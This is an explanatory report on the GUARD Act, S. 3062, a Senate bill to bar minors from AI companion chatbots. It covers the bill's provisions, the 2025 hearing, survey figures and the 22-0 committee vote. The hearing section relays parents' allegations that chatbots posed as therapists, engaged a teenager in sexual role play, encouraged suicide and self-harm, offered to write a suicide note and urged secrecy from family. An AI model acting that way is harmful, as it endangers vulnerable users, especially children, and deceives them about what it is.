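# The GUARD Act in Congress: from its introduction in October 2025 to the Senate floor

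## What is the GUARD Act, and where does it stand?

The GUARD Act is a bill in the United States Senate that would bar people under 18 from using AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a friendship, a romance or some other relationship. Companies that run these chatbots would have to check that each user is an adult. The bill would also create two federal crimes, with fines of up to $250,000 per offense, for companies that knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them toward suicide, self-injury or violence.

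As of June 13, 2026, the bill was No. 406 on the Senate Legislative Calendar, according to the *GUARD Act* page on wtfvote, a website that tracks bills in Congress. That made it eligible for a vote by the full Senate, but none had taken place.

The GUARD Act (S. 3062) is short for the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) lists Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, as the sponsor and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, as the first of 19 cosponsors. Including Hawley, they are 13 Democrats and seven Republicans, from Chris Murphy and Peter Welch on the left to Mike Lee and Tom Cotton on the right.

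### What an AI companion is

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for company rather than for help with a task. It keeps the same persona from one conversation to the next, such as a best friend, a girlfriend or a cartoon character. It replies affectionately, and users tell it about their day and their troubles. A well-known example is Replika, an app that offers each user a personal AI friend.

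A general assistant runs on much the same technology as a companion chatbot. Someone asks it for help with algebra or a cover letter, gets an answer and leaves, but it can often play an old friend passably if asked. The bill therefore classifies a chatbot by how it behaves, whatever the product is called. An assistant sold for office work could count as a companion if it keeps up a persona and simulates an emotional bond with the user.

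The bill doesn't cover an airline's customer-service bot that can only rebook flights. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the replacement text that Hawley put before the committee, exempts software that gives limited replies on one narrow subject.

Under that text, every chatbot within the bill's scope would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system and not a human. It could not pose as a licensed therapist, doctor or lawyer. It would also have to display a notice, at the start and at regular intervals, that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The two new crimes would also cover all of these chatbots, but the age checks and the ban on minors would apply only to AI companions.

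Hawley's original bill would have made all chatbots verify a user's age, but the committee replaced that text. After the committee vote, Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, mistakenly reported that the bill would still do this. The bill's official title adds to the confusion because it still begins "To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures" and doesn't mention companions.

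The companion rules would also affect adults. On the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account and could restore each one only after verifying that the user was an adult. Users could prove their age with a government ID, or with a bank or app-store account verified with one, but not by typing in a birth date. Companies would have to repeat the check periodically.

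### How a Senate bill becomes law

Congress has two chambers, the Senate and the House of Representatives, and both must pass the same text before it can go to the president. A bill that starts in the Senate goes through these stages:

1. **Introduction.** A senator files the text, and it receives a number.
2. **Referral.** The Senate sends the bill to the committee that handles its subject.
3. **Markup.** The committee meets to debate the bill, amend it and vote on whether to send it on.
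4. **Reporting.** The committee formally hands the approved text to the full Senate.
5. **Calendar.** The bill joins the list of measures that the Senate may take up.
6. **Floor vote.** The full Senate passes or rejects the bill, with or without a recorded vote.
7. **The other chamber.** The House takes up the bill, and if it changes the text, the two chambers have to agree on one version.
8. **Signature.** The president signs the bill into law or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

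S. 3062 has completed the first five stages, which is farther than most bills get. It has not completed the sixth, though some trackers make it look that way. For example, Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* page lists a "Senate" step dated May 11, 2026, but on that day the bill only went onto the calendar, and the Senate did not vote on it.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "calendar," which suggests a scheduled date. On the day of the committee vote, Senator Katie Britt's office announced in *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* that the bill would now head to the floor for a vote. A vote had become possible, but nobody had scheduled one. Calendar numbers follow the order in which bills arrive, but the Senate doesn't have to take them up in that order. LegiList, another tracking site, shows that a different Judiciary Committee bill joined the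 calendar as No. 410 on May 19, eight days after S. 3062. The Senate passed that bill on June 10 by voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted, and notified the House two days later, when S. 3062 still had not moved.

Bills can also sit on the calendar for a long time. The U.S. Senate's *Calendar of Business* (2026) for September 15 has order numbers past 550 and still carries an October 2025 agreement about a defense spending bill at No. 136. Any bill unfinished when the current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce a new one.

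### The dates so far

- **October 28, 2025.** Hawley introduced the bill with five cosponsors: Blumenthal, Britt, Mark Warner, Murphy and Mark Kelly. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the same day, as the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025) records.
- **April 30, 2026.** The Judiciary Committee voted 22-0 to send the bill to the full Senate with a new text. On the same day House members introduced a companion bill, H.R. 8623, which Congress Docket shows going to two House committees, Judiciary and Energy and Commerce.
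- **May 11, 2026.** Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, reported the bill without a written report, and it went onto the calendar as No. 406. These are the last two of the five official actions in Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* entry, another tracker's copy of the record.
- **June 13, 2026.** The latest action was still the calendar placement of May 11.
- **September 15, 2026.** The Senate's calendar for the day opened with seven agreements about how to handle particular measures on the floor. None of them concerned S. 3062.

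The committee voted on Thursday, April 30, the date on the Office of Senator Hawley's press release, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Grassley filed the result on May 11, so accounts that put the vote in May have probably confused it with the filing.

The press release describes the vote as unanimous but gives no count. The 22-0 figure comes from The Machine Herald (2026), a news site that publishes machine-written articles. It credits the figure to Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress. The Machine Herald is a weak source, but the figure matches the size of the Judiciary Committee, which has 12 Republicans and 10 Democrats. A 22-0 vote would mean that all of them voted yes.

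Committees can attach a written report explaining what a bill does and why they changed it, but they often don't. The note "No written report" appears on page after page of the September calendar. Because S. 3062 has no report, there is no official explanation of why the committee rewrote it, and anyone who wants to know has to compare the two texts and go by what senators said.

### Other bills with the same name

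At least six other bills in the 119th Congress, not counting the House companion, are also called the "GUARD Act". Two of the six have made real progress and are easy to mistake for the chatbot bill.

| Bill | Subject | Introduced | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3062 | AI chatbots and minors | October 28, 2025 | Senate calendar, No. 406 |
| H.R. 8623 | AI chatbots and minors (House companion) | April 30, 2026 | Referred to two House committees |
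| S. 2544 | Financial fraud, chiefly against older people | July 30, 2025 | Senate calendar, No. 317 |
| H.R. 2978 | Financial fraud, chiefly against older people | April 21, 2025 | Approved in a House committee, 52-0 |

In S. 2544 and H.R. 2978, GUARD stands for Guarding Unprotected Aging Retirees from Deception. These bills would let state, local and tribal police spend certain federal grants on investigating scams, and do not address companion chatbots or age checks.

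H.R. 2978 is the more likely source of error. FastDemocracy's *GUARD Act* page, from another bill tracker, dates its 52-0 committee vote to May 13, 2026, two days after S. 3062 reached the Senate calendar. A reader who had followed the chatbot bill through April and May could easily mistake a headline about a unanimous House vote on the GUARD Act for news of that bill. But the chatbot bill's House companion, H.R. 8623, had not had a committee vote. Committee referrals help distinguish the two House bills. Both went to Judiciary, but H.R. 2978 also went to Financial Services, and H.R. 8623 to Energy and Commerce.

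S. 2544 is confusing for a different reason. Its sponsor, Alabama Republican Katie Britt, is also an original cosponsor of S. 3062. Both bills went through the Senate Judiciary Committee and reached the Senate calendar, so "Britt's GUARD Act is awaiting a Senate vote" could describe either one unless the bill number is given.

The remaining four have drawn less notice. Senator John Cornyn of Texas introduced S. 3454, the GUARD Act of 2025, in December 2025, and wtfvote's *GUARD Act of 2025* page lists it as in the Senate Armed Services Committee. Representative Ronny Jackson, also of Texas, has a GUARD Act in the House Armed Services Committee, H.R. 5466, which wtfvote dates to September 2025. On its page for Britt's fraud bill, wtfvote also lists H.R. 4080 and S. 851 as GUARD Acts, along with two Senate bills from the previous Congress. Bill numbers start over every two years, so identifying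 the chatbot bill by number requires both "S. 3062" and "119th Congress".

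## Why was the bill introduced in October 2025?

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act six weeks after he chaired a Senate hearing on chatbots and children. Two of the parents who testified there blamed chatbots for their teenage sons' suicides, and a third, whose son was in a residential treatment center, also blamed chatbots. Hawley had already opened an investigation into Meta over internal rules that let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children.

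### Meta's chatbot rules

On August 14, 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them.

The next day Hawley (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to announce an investigation by the Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which Hawley chairs. Hawley gave Meta until September 19 to hand over incident reports, every version of the rules, and the names of the people who had changed the policy. He also wanted to know whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards.

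The document is some of the firmest evidence from that summer because Meta admitted it was real. It shows what one company permitted, but not how often its chatbots behaved that way.

In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also opened an inquiry into seven chatbot providers. They included Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI, Snap and xAI (Tech Policy Press, 2025).

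### The hearing of September 16

Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the September hearing the first major one that US lawmakers had held on the safety of AI chatbots. It lasted less than two hours. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists five witnesses: three parents, a child-safety advocate and a psychologist. Hawley said the subcommittee had invited the companies, and Zuckerberg personally, but no company sent anyone.

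Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, spoke about her oldest son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024 at the age of 14. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with fictional characters. One chatbot imitated Daenerys Targaryen from "Game of Thrones," Courthouse News reported when Garcia spoke to a Georgia Senate committee.

Garcia told the subcommittee that the chatbots engaged in sexual role play with Sewell, posed as romantic partners and falsely claimed to be licensed psychotherapists. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, the chatbot never told him it was an AI or that he should talk to a human. On his last night, he asked what would happen if he came home to it right then. It replied, "Please do, my sweet king," and he died minutes later. Garcia had sued Character.AI's parent company, its two founders and Google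 in the fall of 2024. She said the company was refusing to show her Sewell's final messages, claiming they were trade secrets.

Matthew Raine's son Adam died in April 2025, at 16. Adam had started using OpenAI's ChatGPT for homework, and his parents thought it was a study tool. After his death, they found months of conversations about suicide. By Raine's count, ChatGPT mentioned the subject 1,275 times in six months, six times as often as Adam did. Raine said the chatbot also discouraged Adam from letting his family see he was in danger, and offered to write a suicide note.

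Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, noted that, according to Raine's written statement, ChatGPT had referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times, so it had detected that he needed help. Raine said it kept encouraging him when he ignored the referrals. Adam's case also matters for the scope of any law on AI companions, because ChatGPT is a general assistant that he came to use as a confidant.

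The third parent, listed in the record as Jane Doe, is a mother of four from East Texas. Her son, who has autism, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's App Store rated it for ages 12 and up. She said he became paranoid within months, had daily panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and began to harm himself. She later found chats in which chatbots encouraged the self-harm and blamed it on his parents. In one chat, a chatbot described killing his parents as an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

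Doe's family had set those limits, turned on parental controls and kept him off social media. Hawley emphasized this because companies and parenting experts often say that more involved parents would prevent such harm.

Doe testified that Character.AI had pushed her lawsuit into private arbitration, citing terms that capped its liability at $100. Hawley described this as an offer of "100 bucks," and she agreed, although a cap on liability is not an offer to settle. *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* (Belanger, 2025) presents the forced arbitration as an allegation.

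#### What was established, and what was alleged

Nobody disputes that Sewell and Adam died or that their parents had gone to court. The parents' claims that the chatbots caused the harm and that the companies deliberately designed them to hook children were still allegations. The parents also quoted from chat logs, which can show what a chatbot wrote to a boy in distress but not what he would have done without the chatbot.

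Doe offered the most direct evidence of cause. She said her son had never harmed himself before a chat introduced the idea, and that his first injuries dated from the same time. The timing suggests the chat may have contributed, but he was also becoming isolated and depressed in those months, and it's hard to tell from outside which came first.

On the day of the hearing, another family sued Character.AI over the suicide of their 13-year-old, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

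#### The expert witnesses

Robbie Torney represented Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for children and lobbies on online safety. The group had worked with a Stanford Medicine lab to test chatbots, using accounts that posed as teenagers. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025) reported that Meta AI gave appropriate crisis help in only about one in five conversations that clearly involved suicide or self-harm. According to the testimony, The Washington Post reviewed the tests and confirmed many of the results. The testers were looking for failures, so their results are good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but are much less useful for estimating how often an ordinary teenager would get a dangerous reply.

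Mitch Prinstein (2025), testifying for the American Psychological Association in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, argued that adolescents are unusually sensitive to social feedback and that chatbots exploit this by agreeing with almost everything. Prinstein also argued that time spent with a chatbot takes away practice at real friendship, including the arguments. But when Senator Britt asked about long-term effects, Prinstein said the field desperately needed more research because AI had "just started."

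#### What the witnesses and senators wanted

Britt asked each witness to name one thing that AI companies or Congress could do. Garcia wanted proper age verification so that nobody under 18 could use chatbots. Torney called for "robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." Doe asked for safety testing before release. Raine called parental controls the bare minimum and said he wouldn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old that way either. Prinstein asked for frequent reminders that the chatbot isn't human, a ban on chatbots calling themselves therapists, limits on the use of children's data, and clear rules on liability.

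The GUARD Act centers on age checks and a ban for minors, which Garcia and Torney both asked for. Its disclosure rules resemble Prinstein's requests. Doe's first request was for safety testing before release, which the Act does not require.

The senators talked mostly about lawsuits. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, promoted the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm that their systems cause. Hawley said that letting victims sue was "the reform we ought to start with." Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, pressed for their Kids Online Safety Act, which would give online platforms a legal duty of care toward children. The Senate had passed an earlier version 91-3, but it stalled in the House. Blumenthal added that chatbots might need a separate bill.

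No senator at the hearing proposed barring minors from AI companions. Klobuchar came closest, asking whether chatbots should be interacting with young users at all. The bill as introduced gives families no right to sue and leaves enforcement to the US attorney general and state attorneys general. The hearing therefore explains the bill's subject and timing better than it explains the remedy Hawley chose.

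Two days later Hawley widened the investigation by requesting documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, with a deadline of October 17 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). He introduced the GUARD Act eleven days after that deadline.

### The CHAT Act

Another Republican, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, had already introduced a bill with many of the same provisions in September 2025, the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act. The *CHAT Act* would require companies to make every user of a companion chatbot have an account. Companies would also have to freeze existing accounts on the day the law took effect and restore each one only after checking the user's age.

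The GUARD Act contains the same steps as Husted's bill in nearly the same words, and the two official titles begin identically. Either Hawley's drafters worked from Husted's text or both bills came from a common draft.

| | CHAT Act | GUARD Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who must verify age | Users of companion chatbots | Users of all covered chatbots |
| Minors and companions | Allowed with a parent's verified consent | Banned |
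| Sexually explicit chatbots | Blocked for minors | New federal crime |
| Suicidal thoughts | Alert to the parent, crisis line for the user | New crime for chatbots that encourage suicide |
| Reminder that it is an AI | At the start and at least every 60 minutes | At the start and every 30 minutes |
| Main federal enforcer | FTC | Attorney general |
| Takes effect | One year after enactment | 180 days after enactment |

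The bills differ most in the role they give parents. Husted's would let a parent decide whether a 15-year-old may use a companion, and would require the company to alert that parent if the child expressed suicidal thoughts. Hawley's gives parents no such choice. Doe's testimony supports the case for a ban, since her family's controls had failed. But those controls didn't alert her to what was in the chats, which Husted's bill would try to do, at least for suicidal thoughts.

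Husted's bill is also more lenient toward companies. It would protect a company from liability if the company relied in good faith on the age information users gave, followed the FTC's guidance and kept to accepted industry standards.

### The press conference of October 28

Hawley presented the bill at a press conference with Blumenthal, Britt, Warner and Murphy. Bereaved parents attended, and a photograph in Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* shows Garcia speaking there. The fifth original cosponsor, Arizona Democrat Mark Kelly, doesn't appear in the announcement.

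The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025) quotes all five senators:

- **Hawley** said chatbots use "fake empathy" to build relationships with children and that some encourage suicide. He argued that Congress has a moral duty to set "bright-line rules."
- **Blumenthal** made the case for penalties. He said companies had put profit ahead of child safety so consistently that nobody should trust them to fix the problem themselves.
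- **Britt** pointed to the alarming incidents of recent months and called the bill "a critical first step."
- **Murphy** said companions leave teenagers isolated, and accused companies of fighting regulation because they profit from addiction. He wanted criminal liability when a product pushes a minor toward self-harm.
- **Warner** said Congress and the industry couldn't wait for more children to get hurt, and asked for clear guardrails against manipulative conversations.

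The announcement also states as fact that chatbots had directly prompted suicides and self-harm among the attending parents' children, a claim the families were still trying to prove in court.

### Do 70 percent of American children use these products?

At the press conference, Hawley said that "more than seventy percent of American children are now using these AI products." He had made almost the same claim about "AI chatbots" in his September letters to the companies. He named no source in either statement, but the number almost certainly comes from Common Sense Media. Torney had cited its figure of 72 percent in testimony to Hawley's subcommittee two days before Hawley sent those letters.

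*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, conducted the survey between April 30 and May 14, 2025. Seventy-two percent of the teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. Fifty-two percent said they used one at least a few times a month, and 13 percent said they used one daily.

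Hawley's version overstates the survey result in two ways. The survey covered only teenagers, so its result can't be applied to "American children" in general. And the 72 percent includes anyone who had tried a companion once, while "are now using" suggests a habit. The figure for regular users was 52 percent. In a letter to Meta, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, correctly described the 72 percent as the share of teens who had used companions at least once.

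The 72 percent figure may also be too high. The survey defined companions as digital friends or characters built for personal conversation, and told respondents to leave out homework helpers. But it counted ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions, and Robb and Mann warn that some respondents may have included ordinary chatbot use. Robb, who heads research at Common Sense Media, raised the same possibility with Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, but thought that a lot of teenagers were probably using companions anyway.

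A later survey strengthens the doubt. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 64 percent of 1,458 teenagers used chatbots of any kind, about three in ten of them daily. Companions are only one kind of chatbot, so their share should be smaller than Pew's total, but the earlier figure was larger. The questions differed, and "have used at least once" will always include more people than "use," but the gap still suggests overcounting. Pew interviewed the teenagers between September 25 and October 9, 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2026), but published the result in December, too late for the sponsors to use. *A survey of 1,458 US teens*, a summary by the news aggregator Ben's Bites, gives Pew's figures as 9 percent for Character.AI and 59 percent for ChatGPT.

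Robb and Mann found that 33 percent of teenagers used companions for social interaction, including conversation practice, emotional support, role play, friendship and romance. That figure is a better measure of the relationships that worried the sponsors. Only 9 percent described a companion as a friend or best friend. Among those who had used companions, 80 percent spent more time with real friends than with companions, though a third had discussed a serious matter with a chatbot instead of a person.

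Murphy's claim at the press conference that "nearly 70 percent of teenagers are turning to chatbots as a substitute for friendship" is much harder to defend. The announcement gives no source for it, and nothing in Robb and Mann comes close to supporting it.

Torney also said at the hearing that only 37 percent of parents knew their children were using AI, and Britt repeated this alongside the figure on AI companions as if both described the same families. In his written testimony, Torney cites a separate 2024 study of generative AI in general for the 37 percent, so it doesn't measure how many parents know about companions.

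Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a later survey that included younger children, found that 67 percent of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot by March 2026. Among those who used any form of AI, 37 percent had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of all the children surveyed. When asked where they would take such problems first, 5 percent of the children chose a chatbot.

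## How did the bill get from introduction to a 22-0 committee vote?

In the six months after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, it gained cosponsors, but the Judiciary Committee took no recorded action on it. The committee first put the bill on an agenda for April 23, 2026, and approved it on April 30 after replacing the whole text. All 22 members voted yes, though at least two said at the meeting that they wanted further changes.

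### From five cosponsors to 19

Hawley started with five cosponsors and had 19 by the day of the vote. Cosponsors are senators who publicly support a colleague's bill by adding their names to it, but they don't have to vote for it later.

| When they joined | New cosponsors | Running total | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Blumenthal, Britt, Warner, Murphy, Kelly | 5 | 4 | 1 |
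| By December 10, 2025 | Gallego, Lee, Lankford, Cotton, Welch, Hassan | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| After December 10 and before the vote | Cortez Masto, Kaine, Gillibrand, Ricketts, Blackburn, Whitehouse, Durbin | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| April 30, 2026 | Coons | 19 | 13 | 6 |

Democrats outnumber Republicans among the bill's backers, even counting Hawley, which is a little unusual for a Republican-sponsored bill in a Senate that Republicans control.

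The Government Publishing Office's record of the reported bill lists all 19 cosponsors under October 28, 2025, as if they had all joined Hawley on the first day. Official reprints routinely do this. The bill as Hawley first filed it lists five cosponsors.

*Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) announced seven new cosponsors on December 10, but only six were new because Mark Kelly had been on the bill since October.

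Four of the senators in that announcement gave quite different reasons for signing. Tom Cotton of Arkansas talked about sexually explicit material and age checks. James Lankford of Oklahoma wanted safety standards that parents could rely on. Mike Lee of Utah compared chatbots to online predators and accused technology companies of lying to children. Peter Welch of Vermont was worried about chatbots that encourage young people to hurt themselves or others. The bill combines age checks, a ban and new crimes, so each of them had something to support. That probably helps explain how it attracted senators who agree on little else.

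Welch also said that "nearly three-quarters of all young people" were turning to unregulated chatbots. This looks like another overstated version of Common Sense Media's 72 percent figure.

The announcement also listed outside supporters, including the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network, the National Parents Union and the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group.

The number of cosponsors on the Judiciary Committee mattered most for the committee vote. In October, the only ones were Hawley, Blumenthal and Britt. Lee and Welch joined them in December, and Marsha Blackburn and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, joined later. The last two were Dick Durbin, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons of Delaware, who brought the total to nine.

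Durbin probably became a cosponsor in the second half of April. A preview of the April 23 meeting by Legis1, a congressional news service, did not list him among the bill's cosponsors on the committee. It did quote him from April 14, when he joined Hawley and New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, in calling on Congress to protect children online. Coons became a cosponsor on the day of the vote. By then, nine of the committee's 22 members, including Hawley, had sponsored or cosponsored the bill.

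### The missing week in April

Legis1 expected the committee to vote on April 23 at 2:15 p.m. The agenda had three bills: the GUARD Act, a bill on carjacking, and TREY's Law, Ted Cruz's bill to stop nondisclosure agreements from silencing victims of child sexual abuse. The committee voted on the GUARD Act one week later.

A one-week delay is normal in this committee. Rule I.3 of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* lets the chairman or any member hold over an agenda item until the next meeting or for one week, whichever is later. They don't have to give a reason or win a vote. Holding over new items is close to automatic. For example, in *Prepared Opening Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa*, Grassley (2026) said on March 5 that two nominees were on the list for the first time, "so we'll hold them over for future consideration."

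Somebody may have held over the GUARD Act on April 23, but no official document has turned up to confirm it, and the committee may not have met at all. The committee regularly meets on Thursdays when the Senate is in session. According to the Senate Press Gallery's *Day* (2026), the Senate adjourned at 3:49 that morning and wasn't due back until Monday, April 27. After being up most of the night, senators may well have gone home.

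Grassley planned a vote on TREY's Law for April 30, but the committee held it over that day under Rule I.3. This also suggests that nobody had held it over on April 23, since a second hold a week later would be odd, although the rule doesn't expressly forbid one.

I think a meeting was canceled, but the evidence is circumstantial. If it was, April 30 was the first time the committee met with the GUARD Act on its agenda. Any of the 22 members could have delayed the vote by a week, but none did.

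### The markup of April 30

The committee met with 14 nominations and six bills on the agenda. Grassley (2026), in *Grassley Opens Judiciary Committee Executive Business Meeting*, welcomed the bereaved parents and other families in the room and said their children had been victims of "harmful manipulation by Character.AI."

The day before the vote, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Hawley’s AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee* that the bill was expected to have the votes. Mitchell, writing for The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, relied on one unnamed source and counted only three Democratic cosponsors, when there were about a dozen.

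In the first of two steps, the committee adopted Hawley's substitute by unanimous consent, which means that nobody objected and the members didn't cast individual votes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026) calls the substitute a managers' amendment, the usual name for a package of changes that a bill's leading supporters put together before a meeting.

The agenda on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Executive Business Meeting* (2026) page lists no other amendment to the bill. Senators who disliked parts of the bill had either settled their differences with Hawley beforehand or decided to raise them later. Any bargaining over the new text happened in private.

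Roll Call reported that the substitute amendment was released to the public only after the meeting, which caused a good deal of confusion. The first version of Mollenkamp's Roll Call story, *Ban on kids' companion chatbots advanced by Senate committee*, gave the correct vote but described the old bill, with fines of $100,000 and age checks for chatbots in general. Roll Call then updated the story to match the substitute, but other outlets had already picked up the first version, which is still online.

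Even a cosponsor's office seems to have worked from old material. *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) summarized the bill in the same three points that Hawley's office used in December. Those points include the crime involving sexual content but omit the one involving suicide and violence.

The committee then voted by roll call on whether to send the amended bill to the full Senate. The official results list all 22 members under "aye" and none under "nay," which confirms the count reported in the press.

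The 22-0 vote was the only unanimous one of the committee's eight recorded votes that day. Three of the others, all on nominees, split 12-10 along party lines. Even the carjacking bill, which had cosponsors from both parties, drew four no votes.

### The six proxy votes

Six of the 22 yes votes came by proxy from absent senators: Republicans Thom Tillis and Eric Schmitt, and Democrats Coons, Mazie Hirono, Alex Padilla and Welch. They told the committee in advance how to record their votes. Under the committee's rules, a senator can do this in writing, by phone or through personal instructions, but the instructions must cover the specific matter being voted on.

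Proxy votes count toward the tally but not toward the number of senators who must be present. To send a bill to the floor, at least 12 of the committee's 22 members must be physically present, and a majority of those present must support it. Sixteen senators voted for the GUARD Act in person, so it would have cleared the committee without any proxies.

A senator who voted by proxy may still have attended part of the meeting. Padilla and Coons both voted in person on the carjacking bill that day, and Padilla spoke about the GUARD Act. They had probably left for other business by the time the clerk called the roll on it.

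### What the senators said

Hawley presented the bill as restrained. Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* quotes him calling its approach "very modest" and saying the sponsors "could've gone a lot broader, and there were times I thought we should have." He also stressed that the bill wouldn't ban chatbots altogether and that companies could still offer children suitable ones for learning and leisure.

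Hawley gave Senator Katie Britt part of the credit for the bill. In remarks her office published, he recalled that she had asked him after a hearing why Congress could never do anything to protect kids. He didn't say which hearing.

Britt argued that companies able to build such powerful machines could also stop them from steering children toward suicide. "It is sick that we're having to sit here to make them do that," she said. She asked the leaders of both parties to bring the bill to the floor quickly, which the committee cannot force them to do.

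Sen. Richard Blumenthal was less celebratory, warning that the bill "is not across the finish line," according to a transcript in his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. He expected technology companies to send "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" and to rely on the First Amendment. NetChoice, an industry group, had already asked the committee to reject the bill.

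Blumenthal then asked his colleagues to talk to senators outside the committee, who hadn't heard the debate and might never have met the parents. The parents' testimony had clearly moved many committee members. Parents had also held a vigil in front of the Capitol the week before.

John Cornyn of Texas said that unregulated AI companions had harmed children across the country, and praised Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, for her work on the issue. He entered into the record two letters Paxton had organized, both urging Congress to put guardrails on AI.

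*Cornyn Backs AI Guardrails to Prevent Child Abuse* (Office of Sen. John Cornyn, 2026) quotes Cornyn as "glad to be a cosponsor of this bill" in a statement that covers both the GUARD Act and TREY's Law. He almost certainly meant TREY's Law. He isn't a cosponsor of the GUARD Act, but the committee's agenda lists him as a cosponsor of TREY's Law, and he had just been talking about Texas's version of that law.

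Democrats Amy Klobuchar, Cory Booker and Whitehouse wanted to go further than the bill and used the debate to call for repealing Section 230, the part of a 1996 law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. They argued that a committee willing to protect children from chatbots should also protect them from other platforms.

### Why did senators with doubts vote yes?

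Padilla, a California Democrat, said he had "questions and concerns" about the privacy and security risks of age verification, which adults would also have to complete. He called the legislation "very, very important" and asked to keep working on the age verification section. He voted yes by proxy.

Cruz voted yes in person and then immediately asked for revisions. According to Medill News Service, he said that chatbots could benefit children and pointed to the Alpha School in Texas, which he credited with "extraordinary results using AI with kids." The bill does not ban all chatbots for children, though Medill describes Cruz as objecting to such a ban. Minors could still use a chatbot that teaches algebra unless it also counted as a companion. Cruz's worry makes more sense as one about which chatbots count as companions, since a friendly tutor with a name and a personality might qualify.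 Earlier that week, he had introduced his own chatbot bill, which relies on family accounts and parental controls.

The two senators' votes were consistent, because the committee was deciding whether to send the bill on, and a senator can support that while planning to change the bill on the floor. Voting no would have meant opposing a child-safety bill in front of parents whose children had died, and it would have achieved little because the bill was going to pass anyway.

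For the same reason, I hesitate to treat all 22 as firm supporters of the text. Thirteen of them, eight Republicans and five Democrats, had not cosponsored it. Some of the 13 may not have got around to signing, but others, like Cruz and Padilla, had reservations that the substitute didn't resolve.

The vote shows that opposition on the committee was weak. Nobody voted against the bill, nobody else filed an amendment, and apparently nobody asked for a delay on April 30. Senators who found the bill unacceptable could easily have done any of these. The committee divides over most other business, including the nominees it voted on that morning.

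The 22-0 vote is much weaker evidence of support among the other 78 senators. Eleven of them were cosponsors, so 33 senators had either voted for the bill or cosponsored it, and the other 67 had done neither.

### The report of May 11

The committee voted on April 30 to report the bill to the Senate. Grassley reported it on May 11 with Hawley's substitute amendment but without a written report.

A written report explains the bill and normally includes a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office. Members can add their own views, including objections. Judges sometimes consult these reports when the wording of a law is unclear.

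The lack of a report matters most where the GUARD Act's wording is open to argument. A court wouldn't have to follow Hawley's assurance that companies could still offer chatbots suitable for children, because it is one senator's description of the bill. Padilla also didn't have the usual place to put his privacy concerns in writing, so they are mainly found in the recording of the meeting and in news stories.

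The reported bill runs to 28 pages because the Senate prints the original text first, struck through, and then the substitute in italics. The strikethrough can disappear when someone copies the text or opens it in a plain format, so a reader who starts at the top may be reading provisions that the committee deleted.

### Wrong dates for the vote

The committee sent out its official results at 6:11 p.m. on April 30, the day of the vote, but other dates are in circulation.

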